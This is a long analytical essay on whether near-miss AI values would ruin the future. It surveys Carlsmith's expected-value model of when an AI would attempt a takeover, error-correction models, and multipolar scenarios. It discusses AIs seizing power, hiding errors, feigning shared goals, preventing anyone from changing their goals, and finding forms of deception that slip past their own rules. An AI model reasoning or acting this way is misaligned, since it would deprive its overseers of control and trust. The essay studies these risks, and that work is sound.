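Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give several reasons to doubt it in Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays on how good the future could be if humanity survives. People with different ideas of a good life agree about health and wealth today largely because these help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new clinic. If they could design new minds, the first might create beings that feel uniform bliss and want almost nothing, while the second might create beings that get everything they want but enjoy little of it.

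People also conform under pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Such agreement might not last among people who no longer needed each other's approval.

Forethought also models reflection as a random walk through a space of moral views. If two people start at the same point, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so reflecting 100 times as long puts them 10 times as far apart. But the model assumes that nothing pulls them back together. The distance would stop growing if a common human nature pulled them back, so the model shows how views could diverge but gives little reason to expect that they will.

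It also matters why people would agree. If they would agree because some moral truths are evident to any sufficiently intelligent being, an AI should find those truths too, and its slight errors might disappear. Shared psychology resolves the dilemma only if agreement requires starting from roughly human values. Even then, the agreement might have to be very precise. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to settle which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.

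**Valuing what others want for its own sake.** In the next essay of his series, Carlsmith argues that being nice involves giving other people's preferences some weight for their own sake. If you don't want to die, that alone gives a nice ruler a reason not to kill you, even if your atoms would be useful for something the ruler prefers. He rejects the extreme view that satisfying preferences is all that matters, partly because some people are sadists.

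Niceness could separate people from AIs. Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, thinks that it is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and will not appear in AIs by default. But if an AI can learn the rest of human values from examples, anyone who holds this view has to explain why it would not learn niceness too. Forethought also doubts that niceness would survive long reflection in people. After such reflection, two neighbours might have as little in common as two adults who were best friends at the age of six.

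How much niceness helps also depends on how the ruler combines it with other aims. Suppose a ruler gets 1 point for each galaxy spent on a favourite project and 0.4 points for each galaxy given to everyone else. The others get nothing, just as the AI on the farm cleared all the woodland. Now suppose that what the others get has diminishing returns for the ruler:

$$\text{score} = x + 5\ln y$$

Here *x* is the number of galaxies spent on the project and *y* is the number given to the others. The ruler gives galaxies away until the next one adds less than 1 point, which happens at *y* = 5, so the others get five galaxies whether the ruler controls ten galaxies or 20 billion.

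Some people's values can be satisfied with modest resources. Five galaxies out of 20 billion would be more than enough for people who want peaceful and happy lives for themselves and their descendants, but almost nothing for someone who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. Forethought imagines a division in which people with ordinary values get the Milky Way, total utilitarians get all the other galaxies, and both groups achieve nearly everything they want.

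Carlsmith asks whether, if easily satisfied values protect people from each other, developers could give such values to an AI. If they could, this would weaken the case for fragility in both comparisons. The human side also presents a difficulty, because as people get richer, they satisfy their modest wants and spend the rest on whatever they can never get enough of. That could be the welfare of others, but Forethought points out that it could equally be monuments to themselves or a collection of galaxies. By its rough estimate, billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

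**Nobody has had unlimited power.** One commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that his life would be better with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion, even though he would have a larger share of the power. He argued that if adding people with different values does no harm, something must be wrong with an argument against AIs that rests only on their having different values.

His example is good evidence that people with different values can benefit each other, but only under present conditions. None of the 8 billion people alive can rearrange the world alone, and most of them gain from cooperating. Grace notes that even particularly evil people mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest, and she expects incentives to produce tolerable behavior across a narrower range of values in more capable beings. Human coexistence therefore shows what happens when people search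 their options imperfectly, have limited reach and can object to what others do.

For the same reason, history cannot show that people's values would diverge disastrously under extreme optimization. The evidence for such divergence comes from moral theories, and few people live by a single theory. A utilitarian who also loves her children and keeps her promises might stop well short of replacing her children with something more efficient. Carlsmith's pairs show what could happen to people whose reflection ended in one simple principle, but it is unknown whether reflection usually ends that way.

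### No Easy Eutopia

In *No Easy Eutopia*, another essay in the series, Forethought argues that people could lose most of the value of the future even if no AI were misaligned. It rates futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future, one that goes better than 99.99% of possibilities, is 1. A future rates 0.3 if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future above 0.5 counts as "mostly great".

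The test case is a "common-sense utopia", with a hundred billion free and happy people at any time, little suffering and a restored natural world. It might still contain a serious moral mistake that its inhabitants never notice, such as owning conscious digital beings as property or banning the most valuable experiences as unnatural.

If the value of the future is a product of several factors, one mistake is enough to lose most of it. In Forethought's illustration, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which gives an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average product is about 0.03, and only about one future in 1,300 has a product above 0.5.

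Multiplying the factors assumes what Yudkowsky's cases were meant to show, because a zero in any factor makes the total zero. This is plausible for some combinations, since freedom is worth little to people in constant agony, but it is less plausible that a world with no art would be worth nothing. The factors may also not be independent, because a society that handles one moral question well is probably better than average at handling others.

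The rest of the argument depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose it grows in proportion, so that twice as many happy people are twice as good. A perfect society throughout the Milky Way, with the other galaxies left empty, would then achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. To achieve more than half of what is possible, people would have to use most of the galaxies within reach in nearly the best way.

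If value levels off instead, a modest utopia can come close to the maximum, but the result depends on how good and bad things combine. The table uses an invented curve where *s* good star systems are worth *s*/(*s* + 0.25), and bad ones count equally against the total. About 10²² stars are within reach.

| Future | Value grows in proportion | Value levels off after subtracting bad from good | Value levels off for good and bad separately |
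|---|---|---|---|
| One star system of common-sense utopia | 10⁻²² | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Every star system good except one | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0.2 |
| Half good and half bad, plus one more good | 10⁻²² | 0.8 | About 0 |

On the view in the last column, a single bad star system ruins a universe of good ones, because the value of the good systems has nearly reached its upper limit while the first bad system counts almost in full. On the view in the middle column, one bad system does less damage, but a universe that is half misery is as good as a small utopia. Forethought finds that implausible and concludes that, on most reasonable views, only a narrow range of possible futures would be mostly great.

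It also argues that many views on which value levels off behave like proportional ones. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range a smooth curve is almost straight.

Someone who is unsure which moral view is right cannot simply average the scores each view gives a future. In one of Forethought's examples, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on one view and 0.8 on two others, for an average of about 0.53. But this treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on every view, which Forethought calls arbitrary. The essay also sets aside moral views on which futures cannot be given numbers, and many people may hold such views.

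Forethought asks what would happen if nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes, so the loss in this argument does not come from optimizing hard for a wrong goal. On a proportional view, weak optimization also loses nearly all the possible value, so keeping every system weak and correctable would prevent some disasters but not that loss. Great futures are still possible, though. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed for flight. After working through the arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from below 1% to 5–10% of what it could be.

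### A missed optimum and an empty future

"Worthless" can mean that a future falls far short of the best one or that it contains nothing good. A happy civilization that never leaves the Milky Way and a universe of paperclips both score close to zero as a fraction of the best feasible value, but only the paperclip universe contains nothing good. A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against calling futures "barren" or "hollow" because they achieve only a tiny fraction of that value. Our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of it even with all its harm and pain removed.

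Yudkowsky's original phrase, "almost nothing of worth", describes a future empty of value. His later figure of 0% for a slightly damaged description of happiness could also mean this, or it could be a rounded figure for a future with a very small fraction of the possible value.

Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of loss with a story about people who love paperclips. They are kind, honest and law-abiding, and they grow rich by fair means until they control most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps a secure and ample place to live as they like, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is a very different sort of loss from someone killing everyone and taking their property.

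Forethought's gamble tests how much value a person thinks would be lost by falling short of the best future. Suppose you could choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. If you prefer the guaranteed utopia, you value it more than half as much as the best future. Someone who prefers the coin toss values the utopia less than that, but can still agree that it is full of good lives.

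The distinction makes the dilemma less severe. Another person's ideal future might well miss most of the value you consider possible, especially if your values grow in proportion to resources, but it is much less likely to have no value at all. Carlsmith dislikes experience machines, which Yudkowsky counted as a ruined future, but still considers them worth a lot more than paperclips.

Being human does not make someone a safe ruler. A strict classical utilitarian with unlimited power would have a reason to replace everyone alive with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. The present population's survival depends more on whether a ruler respects other people's lives and property than on what the ruler wants to do with distant galaxies. An AI could have ordinary human opinions about the galaxies and still lack that respect.

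## Whether the argument needs an AI that can take over the world

An AI without that respect does the most damage if nobody can stop it, and most writing on fragility assumes that nobody can. Carlsmith points out that people use the thesis to support three claims: that the future would be worthless after an AI took over, that an AI would take over if doing so were easy, and that it would try even if success were doubtful. These claims depend on the AI having different amounts of power, and the claim about easy takeover does not depend on fragility.

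### What an AI would do after taking over

Yudkowsky's original essay is mostly about how much a future would be worth once something with the wrong values had shaped it. This part of the argument needs fragility, because the orthogonality thesis is not enough by itself. Carlsmith compares the thesis to the fact that a gun can fire at many targets, which is no reason to think that people can't aim it. Expecting disaster from a small mistake also requires believing that the good targets are tiny and that a near miss is about as bad as a wide one. Otherwise, an AI with roughly the right values might take control of the world and run it roughly well.

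People can also reach the same pessimistic conclusion without assuming that human values are fragile. Developers might be so bad at giving goals to AIs that they would miss even a large target, and then it would hardly matter how bad a near miss would be. Carlsmith expects many people who worry about modern machine learning to argue this way first.

Both versions require the AI to end up with enough control to reshape the future, whether it gains that control in a week or over a century.

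### When taking over is easy

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists five things that determine whether a rational AI would try to take over:

- *S*, the value it places on its best option that does not involve a takeover
- *A*, the value it places on the world after a successful takeover
- *I*, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
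- *p*, its chance of success
- *F*, the value it places on the outcome if it tries and fails

He treats the choice as roughly a matter of expected value. On that reading, the AI tries to take over if

$$p\,(A - I) + (1 - p)\,F > S$$

Suppose an AI values its own ideal future at 100, a future run by people at 99, and a failed takeover at 0. It is 99.9% sure a takeover would succeed and does not mind anything it would have to do. Trying to take over then has an expected value of 99.9, compared with 99 for leaving people in charge. The AI therefore takes over for a gain of less than 1%, even though its values and people's are not fragile with respect to each other, since people would have given it nearly everything it wanted.

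One of Bostrom's paperclip-making AIs wants only one paperclip, but takes over the world to make sure it gets it. Carlsmith finds the example's silliness instructive because it shows that Bostrom imagines a takeover would involve almost no effort or risk for the AI.

The same reasoning applies to an AI with excellent values. Yudkowsky has described one approach to safe superintelligence as building a "sovereign", an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and lets nobody stop it. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, observes that a sovereign also takes over the world, and the difference is that people would like the results. When takeover is easy, fragility explains why takeover would be bad but not why it would happen. Carlsmith allows for an exception, since some AIs might object to any takeover as such, for example because they value fairness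 and the sharing of power.

Even a slight dislike of the steps needed to take over can change the result. If the AI dislikes them by just 2 points, trying is worth 97.9, so it leaves people in charge. The usual answer is that a sufficiently capable AI has so many ways to take over that it can find one it does not mind. For instance, an AI trained never to lie might find a form of deception that its own concept of lying does not cover.

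This answer requires still more power. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would make the paperclip slightly more certain, but it would mean a month away from home, hacking computers and building infrastructure. This person would probably stay at home, unless they could take over without losing time with their family. The world would also have to be worth having afterward, and it might not be if they could win it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

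Matthew Barnett, replying to Carlsmith, said he worries less than others do mainly because of the effort and resources a violent takeover would take. Similarly, Grace would like some good romance, and controlling the universe might well help, but it would take far too much effort to consider. An AI might find it much easier than she would. Whether it would be easy enough depends on how much effort it would take and how strong the AI's incentive is, not only on whether an incentive exists.

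### When taking over is hard

Now suppose the AI has only a 30% chance of success. A gain of 1% is no longer enough reason to try, so its decision depends mainly on how much it likes the alternative.

Here Carlsmith applies fragility in reverse. If people stay in control and use superintelligent help to optimize the future for human values, an AI with slightly different values may find the result nearly worthless, just as people would find the AI's ideal future nearly worthless. The invented numbers below illustrate how much this matters. In each case, the AI values a successful takeover at 100 and does not mind the steps required.

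| What the AI faces | Value of not trying | Value of failing | Value of trying at 30% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human-run future that it finds nearly worthless | 1 | 0 | 30 | Tries |
| A human-run future that it finds nearly ideal | 90 | 0 | 30 | Does not try |
| A nearly worthless future, but failure would be terrible | 1 | −50 | −5 | Does not try |
| A nearly worthless future, but people promise it resources worth 40 | 40 | 0 | 30 | Does not try |

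If a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one is worth 0, an AI that values the human-run future at 90 needs more than a 90% chance of success before it tries, while one that values it at 1 needs just over 1%. If fragility holds in reverse, so that a human-run future is worth little by an AI's values, AIs might attempt takeovers long before they could expect to win.

This use of fragility relies on three further assumptions. The AI's own values must be fragile, so that a good human future contains little of what it wants. People must optimize their future intensely enough for the difference between their values and the AI's to affect the outcome. The AI must also care about that distant future. What people eventually do with the galaxies would not matter to an AI that cares only about the next two years.

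People can also change the numbers. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares some of an AI's wants to hunger. Almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if they could not eat otherwise, so stable societies try to make sure people can eat without doing so. Likewise, an AI with wants that take few resources to satisfy could get what it wants by cooperating. But the AI has to believe the offer. If the AI in the last row thinks there is only an even chance that people will keep their promise, not trying is worth about 20 to it, so it tries.

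Another approach is to build AIs that refuse certain actions even when they would like the outcome. Carlsmith grants the fragility thesis for long-term goals that an AI optimizes extremely hard. But he thinks developers should mostly avoid giving AIs such goals and should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely. This leaves more room for error. Adversarial images may fool an image classifier that recognizes cats in a very unhuman way, but it can still sort real photographs well enough to be useful. Similarly, an AI's concept of honesty can be odd as long as it rules out the dangerous options the AI actually meets.

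In the formula, refusal appears as a high *I*. The AI in the first row would give up only if it disliked the necessary steps by nearly 97 points, so mild reluctance would not stop it, but a rule it never breaks would, as long as it could not find a way around that rule. Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help make later ones safe. He considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power.

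### If AI becomes only a large part of the world

Grace describes a future in which no AI gets the chance to take over suddenly. AI becomes a large part of the world's systems, while people keep modifying it, changing its roles and building new versions. The outcome then depends on how strongly the errors push the future off course compared with people's ability to push it back. In the longer run, it also depends on whether people can correct the errors at a deep level before AI makes most decisions.

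Grace thinks the world already works somewhat like this. She repeats the standard argument for an AI catastrophe with corporations in place of AIs. Corporations pursue goals that clearly differ from human values, they seek power, and they can do things no individual can. By that argument, they should be about to destroy everything of value. But people and other organizations have more or less kept the problems they cause under control, so the argument must rely on some difference between AIs and corporations.

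Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers who replied to Grace in 2022, think corporations differ from AI because they can't become more powerful than humanity. A corporation consists of relatively few people, who partly share everyone else's values and have trouble coordinating. An AI may have none of these limits. This is a good reply, but it makes the danger depend on how far and how fast AI's power grows, which is what Grace wanted people to investigate.

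Grace gives no formula for the race between error and correction. The following model is an invented illustration, not taken from her or from any other source. Let *D* be how far the world is off course, in points of value lost out of 100. AI makes a share *a* of the important decisions, and if it made all of them, its mistakes would cost *r* new points a year. People remove existing error at a rate *c*:

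$$\frac{dD}{dt} = r\,a - c\,D$$

If *r*, *a* and *c* stay the same, the loss settles at *ra*/*c*. Suppose *r* is 10 and *c* is 2, so people remove half of any error in about four months. If AI makes half of the decisions (*a* = 0.5), the world stays 2.5 points short of where it could be. The future is still very good, even though the systems are never perfectly aligned.

But people may get worse at correcting AI as they hand more decisions over to it. Suppose *c* falls in proportion to the share of decisions that people still make, so that *c* = 2(1 − *a*). The loss then settles at

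$$D = \frac{r}{2}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}$$

| AI's share of decisions | Loss if correction keeps its full strength | Loss if correction weakens | Value of *r* that keeps the weakened-correction loss at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 45 | 0.12 |
| 99% | 5.0 | Everything | 0.01 |

The last column shows what correcting errors at a deep level would require. By the time AI makes 99% of decisions, its mistakes would have to be about 900 times less harmful than they were at 10%. If the ratio of AI's decisions to people's doubles every year, developers have to halve *r* every year to keep up. The result is much less alarming if AI tools also help people find and fix mistakes, because correction then need not weaken. The model also assumes that every error is reversible and that losses build up smoothly, so it leaves out sudden catastrophes.

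One way correction can fail is by coming too late, because an error spreads while nobody has noticed it. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of Claude's break-ins. A system whose influence doubled every three months would become about five times as influential over such a delay.

Concealing errors is worse than delaying their correction, because people never correct errors they don't find. Suppose AI makes half of the decisions, *r* is 10, and a tenth of the new error stays hidden. The loss from hidden error then grows by half a point a year, reaching 50 points after a century, however quickly people fix the rest. An AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals would hide the errors that matter most.

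People may also see an error but be unable to correct it because they depend on the system. In the model, *c* then falls even though nothing is hidden. The final danger is lock-in, when *c* drops to zero for good, perhaps because an AI prevents anyone from changing its goals. How much people lose then depends on how wrong those goals are when correction ends and how far the AI can still push the world. Grace suspects that people might recognize even a locked-in future as a wondrous utopia, though short of the best one they could imagine. That is possible if the remaining error is small for every outcome the AI can reach. The spiked proxies and omitted values in the mathematical models are a reason to doubt that testing alone could show that the error is that small.

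### A takeover threshold that may move

Jenner and Treutlein think that many of Grace's arguments apply only to AIs slightly more capable than a person, and that developers will not stop there. People want some things that are very hard to achieve, such as the end of all disease. Competition also makes easy aims harder. An AI that places advertisements extremely well might win an election, but once both parties have one, each needs something better. Jenner and Treutlein argue that people will eventually ask AIs to do things harder than disempowering humanity.

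Developers would presumably hold back if they saw stronger systems leading to bad results, but Jenner and Treutlein argue that this trial and error could break down. People might not notice outcomes getting worse, or an alignment method might work up to some level of ability and then fail suddenly and irreversibly. They ask whether humanity ever reaches a permanently safe state, and don't try to predict when such a failure would happen.

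One commenter objected that this argument assumes the rest of the world stays the same. Some possible AI could surely have taken over the world of 2022, but by the time anyone builds it, people will have had more practice at controlling AI and may have other AIs to help them. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a far smaller modern force could probably defeat the same empire. But no soldier today can conquer the world, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. Grace similarly says that "human-level" ability is a moving target, since people keep getting better tools.

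So AI will cross the threshold only if it improves faster than the threshold rises. Suppose an AI has 1% of the power it needs for a takeover. If its power and the threshold both double every year, it stays at 1%. If its power doubles every six months while the threshold still doubles every year, it crosses the threshold in less than seven years.

Jenner and Treutlein accepted in reply that help from other AIs was an important point. But they expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it, so the defence would depend largely on those other AIs, and nobody yet knew whether people could make them trustworthy enough. A sudden leap in one system's ability would also leave the defenders no time to catch up.

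*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives another reason for doubt. Defenders have to protect many weak points, while an attacker needs to succeed at only one. If so, defences might be inadequate even if they improve as fast as the attackers do. But the attacker's advantage is clearer for causing damage than for taking over the world, because an AI that wants control has to win in many places and then keep what it has won.

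The moving threshold offers less protection against a gradual loss of control. Jenner and Treutlein describe a world in which AIs do not kill anyone or break laws in ways that people would notice. In that world, people own the whole economy on paper but find it harder and harder to get what they want. The commenter replied that people already deal with companies and governments that can outwit them, and live far better than people did in the Stone Age. Both sides then agreed that a lot of value might still be lost. The Stone Age comparison reflects only the optimization people have lived with so far, and in many of the experiments and models, a flawed goal also did good before it did harm.

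### The view that the necessary power will come

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. As *IABIED Book Review* reports, they argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

*Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the book's online supplement, guesses that machine intelligence improves abruptly beyond certain thresholds, but says the book's argument doesn't depend on this. The catastrophe imagined in the book comes from AIs not very far beyond human ability. The argument depends on the difference between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to make a mistake irreversible. Researchers can learn a great deal from the weak ones, but the strong ones will be different in many ways, and researchers would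 have to deal with all the important differences in advance.

Gradual progress does not remove this problem, because AIs will still at some point reach a level of power at which nobody has tested them. How reassuring gradual progress is depends on whether AIs give warning signs that people can see and act on before a serious failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI's values to be far from right. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they return to the mind that has every human value except a desire for novelty. They find it implausible, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost surely have stopped the AI from charging ahead before they had finished. They use the example to show that even a small error in an AI's values would probably be catastrophic. Since they expect a much larger error, someone who rejected the fragility thesis could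 still accept much of their case.

They also reject the hope that an AI might care about people a little and set aside a few galaxies for them, as a ruler who gained less from each additional galaxy would. They argue that having some humanlike values is different from having the full set of human values with a low weight. If one of an AI's many preferences is for "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish, including a wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences might also lead it to alter the people it kept, much as conservationists might remove agonizing parasites from nature if they could.

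Yudkowsky and Soares present these as examples, not predictions. The examples show that a phrase has many readings, but not how likely an AI is to adopt a bad one. Carlsmith notes that today's AIs learn early, from vast amounts of human writing, what people mean by words such as "honesty", which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. He agrees that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, and he expects the motives of AIs built with current methods to remain strange in important ways.

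Critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mostly doubt that its conclusion is so certain. MacAskill, responding to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asked how anyone could be so confident that all the work done before the point of no return, including work by AIs nearly as capable as people, will be insufficient. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year, though he gives a 10–20% probability to much faster progress. *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports a similar reservation from the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who admires the book's first two parts but expects the world to change in important ways before anyone builds superintelligence.

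These replies do not show that the work will be sufficient either. MacAskill has put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and he wants the option of slowing AI down. If some mistakes are final, a large chance that correction will work still leaves a serious risk. But the claim that the risk is serious is different from the book's claim, and it leaves more room for measures that help only a little.

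### How much power each claim needs

The argument needs a sudden leap in power only to support the claim that people will have no time to respond. If one AI goes from harmless to unstoppable within weeks, outside correction and improving defences hardly matter. If its power grows over many years, anyone who predicts disaster has to explain why people would fail to correct it in that time. Concealment, dependence and lock-in are possible explanations, and none requires a sudden leap.

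The claim that nearly right values would ruin the future depends on AI eventually gaining great power, whether quickly or slowly. The argument from easy takeover and the prediction by Yudkowsky and Soares also depend on AI gaining great power. All three would be wrong if the power needed for a takeover kept rising beyond AI's reach, unless people gradually lost control without a takeover.

An AI could make a dangerous attempt to take over without a sudden leap in capability or enough power to win. An AI that valued a future run by humans at 1 and a future it controlled at 100 would rationally gamble on a 2% chance of success if failure meant losing only the human-run future. The attempt would probably fail, but it could still kill a great many people. AIs with slightly wrong values that never consider a takeover can also do lasting harm if people correct them too slowly. But if people keep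 the ability to correct them, the harm is limited, and a future that stays slightly worse than the best possible one is still far better than one with almost nothing of value.

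## Many AI systems with slightly wrong goals and no single winner

Several companies and governments are building advanced AI at once, so there may eventually be many powerful systems, none able to impose its goal on the rest. Many people find the fragility thesis much less convincing in such a multipolar world. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Carlsmith asks whether this view is justified.

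### Fragility without a single winner

The multipolar version of the thesis concerns a person, Ann, and many powerful agents whose values all differ at least slightly from hers. According to this version, if those agents optimize the future intensely for their own values, Ann should expect the result to be worth very little to her. Nobody with exactly her values has any power in this scenario, so it does not test whether she could be content with a small share.

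Carlsmith describes two routes to that conclusion. In the first, the agents bargain. Agents with conflicting goals can often all do better by agreeing on a combined goal and pursuing it together. If they can make binding promises, they may end up behaving like a single agent whose values also differ slightly from Ann's, and the original thesis then applies to that agent. In the second, the agents divide the available resources and each optimizes its own share. If a near miss is as bad as a universe of paperclips, then a universe divided among paperclips, staples and thumbtacks is no better for Ann than paperclips everywhere.

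Carlsmith treats both routes as predictions that need evidence, but he can't find a strong reason why a balance of power would help Ann. With more agents, it is more likely that one has exactly her values, but this is still unlikely, and it would change the scenario rather than refute the claim. Rivals might hold each agent to 90% of what it could otherwise achieve, which would rule out the most extreme optimization. However, he could not think of a convincing example, and an agent with fewer options can still pick the best of them. People may also expect something healthy to come from friction between agents. He thinks this idea deserves more work, but nobody has explained why the result would be better by Ann's standards.

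Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of two researchers who replied to the essay, suggested that if a single ruling mind has slightly wrong values, nothing outside it can correct them, and that one mind may overlook something others would notice. He added that agents living among others have reason to reward considerate behaviour and penalize inconsiderate behaviour. He concluded that value is only "kind of fragile", so several attempts help a lot. The pressure to be considerate is real, but it works on agents that need something from one another, and it may not protect people who have nothing to offer. A variety of minds also doesn't help if they all overlook the same thing.

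Matthew Barnett, the other researcher, compared a completely selfish man with the rest of humanity. Everyone else has very different values from his and, together, billions of times his power, so they could easily take everything he owns. But they usually leave him some freedom and a tiny share of the world's resources, because of laws, moral norms and respect for other people. Barnett hopes that misaligned AIs would treat people the same way. Unlike Ann, the selfish man keeps some power, so the example does not answer Carlsmith's question directly. But it may be closer to the real situation, since people currently own everything and would enter a multipolar world with property to defend.

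### Three goods and three agents

An invented example shows when different errors cancel out. Suppose people value three goods by the sum of their logarithms, and there is one unit of resources to divide among them:

$$u = \ln x_1 + \ln x_2 + \ln x_3, \qquad x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1$$

The best division gives each good a third. Suppose three equally powerful agents each value two of the goods as people do and ignore the other. If one of them controlled everything, it would produce none of the good it ignored. That outcome would be as bad as possible, because a logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero.

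If each agent ignores a different good and they divide the resources equally, each splits its third between the two goods it values. Every good then gets a sixth from each of two agents, or a third in total. This is the human optimum, even though every agent has the wrong goal. They reach the same result if they bargain and pursue the sum of their three goals, because that sum counts each good exactly twice:

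$$(\ln x_2 + \ln x_3) + (\ln x_1 + \ln x_3) + (\ln x_1 + \ln x_2) = 2u$$

If all three agents ignore the same good, nobody produces it, whether they bargain or divide the resources. The table also shows two cases in between. For each case, the last column gives the share of the resources that would leave people just as well off if they divided it ideally.

| Goods the agents ignore | Resources for each good | Equivalent share |
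|---|---|---|
| Each of three agents ignores a different good | 33%, 33%, 33% | 100% |
| Two agents ignore the third good, one ignores the first | 33%, 50%, 17% | 91% |
| 99 agents ignore the third good, one ignores the first | 49.5%, 50%, 0.5% | 32% |
| All agents ignore the third good | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0% |

A single dissenter with 1% of the power saves almost a third of the value, partly because the logarithms make the first small amount of each good worth the most.

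The goods may also matter only when the same life contains all of them. Suppose Yudkowsky's three imagined minds each get a third of the universe. One region lacks novelty, another lacks contact with reality and the third lacks consciousness, so no life has all three. If the value of a life is the product of the three goods in it, every life has zero value, even though each mind made a different error.

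Bargaining could still lead to a good outcome here. Suppose each life has one unit of resources to divide among three goods, and each agent values a life by the product of the two goods it cares about. If the three agents split the lives equally, each gives half a unit to each of its two goods, so it gets 1/4 from each of its own lives, or 1/12 on average over all lives. If they instead agree to give every life a third of a unit of each good, each agent gets 1/9 from every life. All three agents are better off by a third, and people get their ideal world. But the agents have to be able to trust the deal, and the gain depends on their exact goals. If each agent valued a life by the square of that product, it would do better by splitting the lives.

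### How similar the errors are likely to be

AI systems are likely to share errors, because developers train them on much the same human writing, with similar methods, and judge them by similar human reactions. If people tend to prefer answers that flatter them, every system trained on their approval may learn to flatter. A company can also run a million copies of one model, and in the three-goods example those copies would count as a single agent, because they all ignore the same thing.

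*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case of a fault spreading from one developer's model to another's. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, then fell into the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The case shows only that such spread is possible, since Sydney did little harm and somebody had to prompt the later model.

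Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues could still fool three different image networks when the networks' outputs were averaged, and models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during security tests. None of this evidence measures how often errors coincide, which is what matters in the example.

Having more AI systems protects only against independent errors. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the fullest reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies. If 20 agents each ignored one of three goods at random, the chance that all of them ignored the same one would be less than one in a billion. If there were also a 10% chance that a flaw in their common training methods made them all ignore the same good, the chance of losing a good entirely would be about 10%, and adding 20 more companies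 that used those methods would not reduce it.

One advantage of a shared error is that once someone finds it in one system, people know to look for it in the others, as Anthropic did after OpenAI disclosed its break-in.

### Growing power over what people can measure

All the agents in the three-goods example have clear goals and pursue them directly. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, described a slower and messier failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part of his story, the failure happens without any AI seizing the world. AI makes society much better at achieving goals that people can measure quickly, while society's ability to achieve other goals lags behind.

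For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but it cannot use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because it has no quick way to measure that. Likewise, a police force can reduce reported crimes by preventing crime, but also by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. An investor's wealth may keep growing on paper while her advisers manipulate her into thinking her money is having the effect she intended.

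People notice these problems at first, and respond by improving the measures and banning the worst abuses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommended a similar process of repeatedly updating proxies. But Christiano expects the system to become too complex for people to repair by reasoning about it. They would then have to find repairs by trial and error too, which requires another measurable goal with the same weakness. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, since they do get richer for a while. A country that slowed down would soon fall behind economically and militarily.

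In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the result to delegating work to 100 billion employees. By the time people want to undo the change, the workforce is collectively much more powerful than they are and could stop them. Almost everyone who does anything in the world also opposes going back.

In Christiano's first ending, present human values lose influence until, by the time civilization spreads to the stars, they are one force among many and not a particularly strong one. People might lose most of the future this way, but this is a milder prediction than a future with almost nothing of worth, depending on how weak human values become and what the other forces produce.

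In the second and worse part of his story, training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well because that helps them gain it. Their incentives change once society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then make a few systems misbehave, which disrupts the conditions the others were trained for, and the failures spread. Having many systems offers little protection, because the same shock changes the incentives of all of them. But the systems with the most influence would also lose the most in a collapse, which gives them a reason to police the rest.

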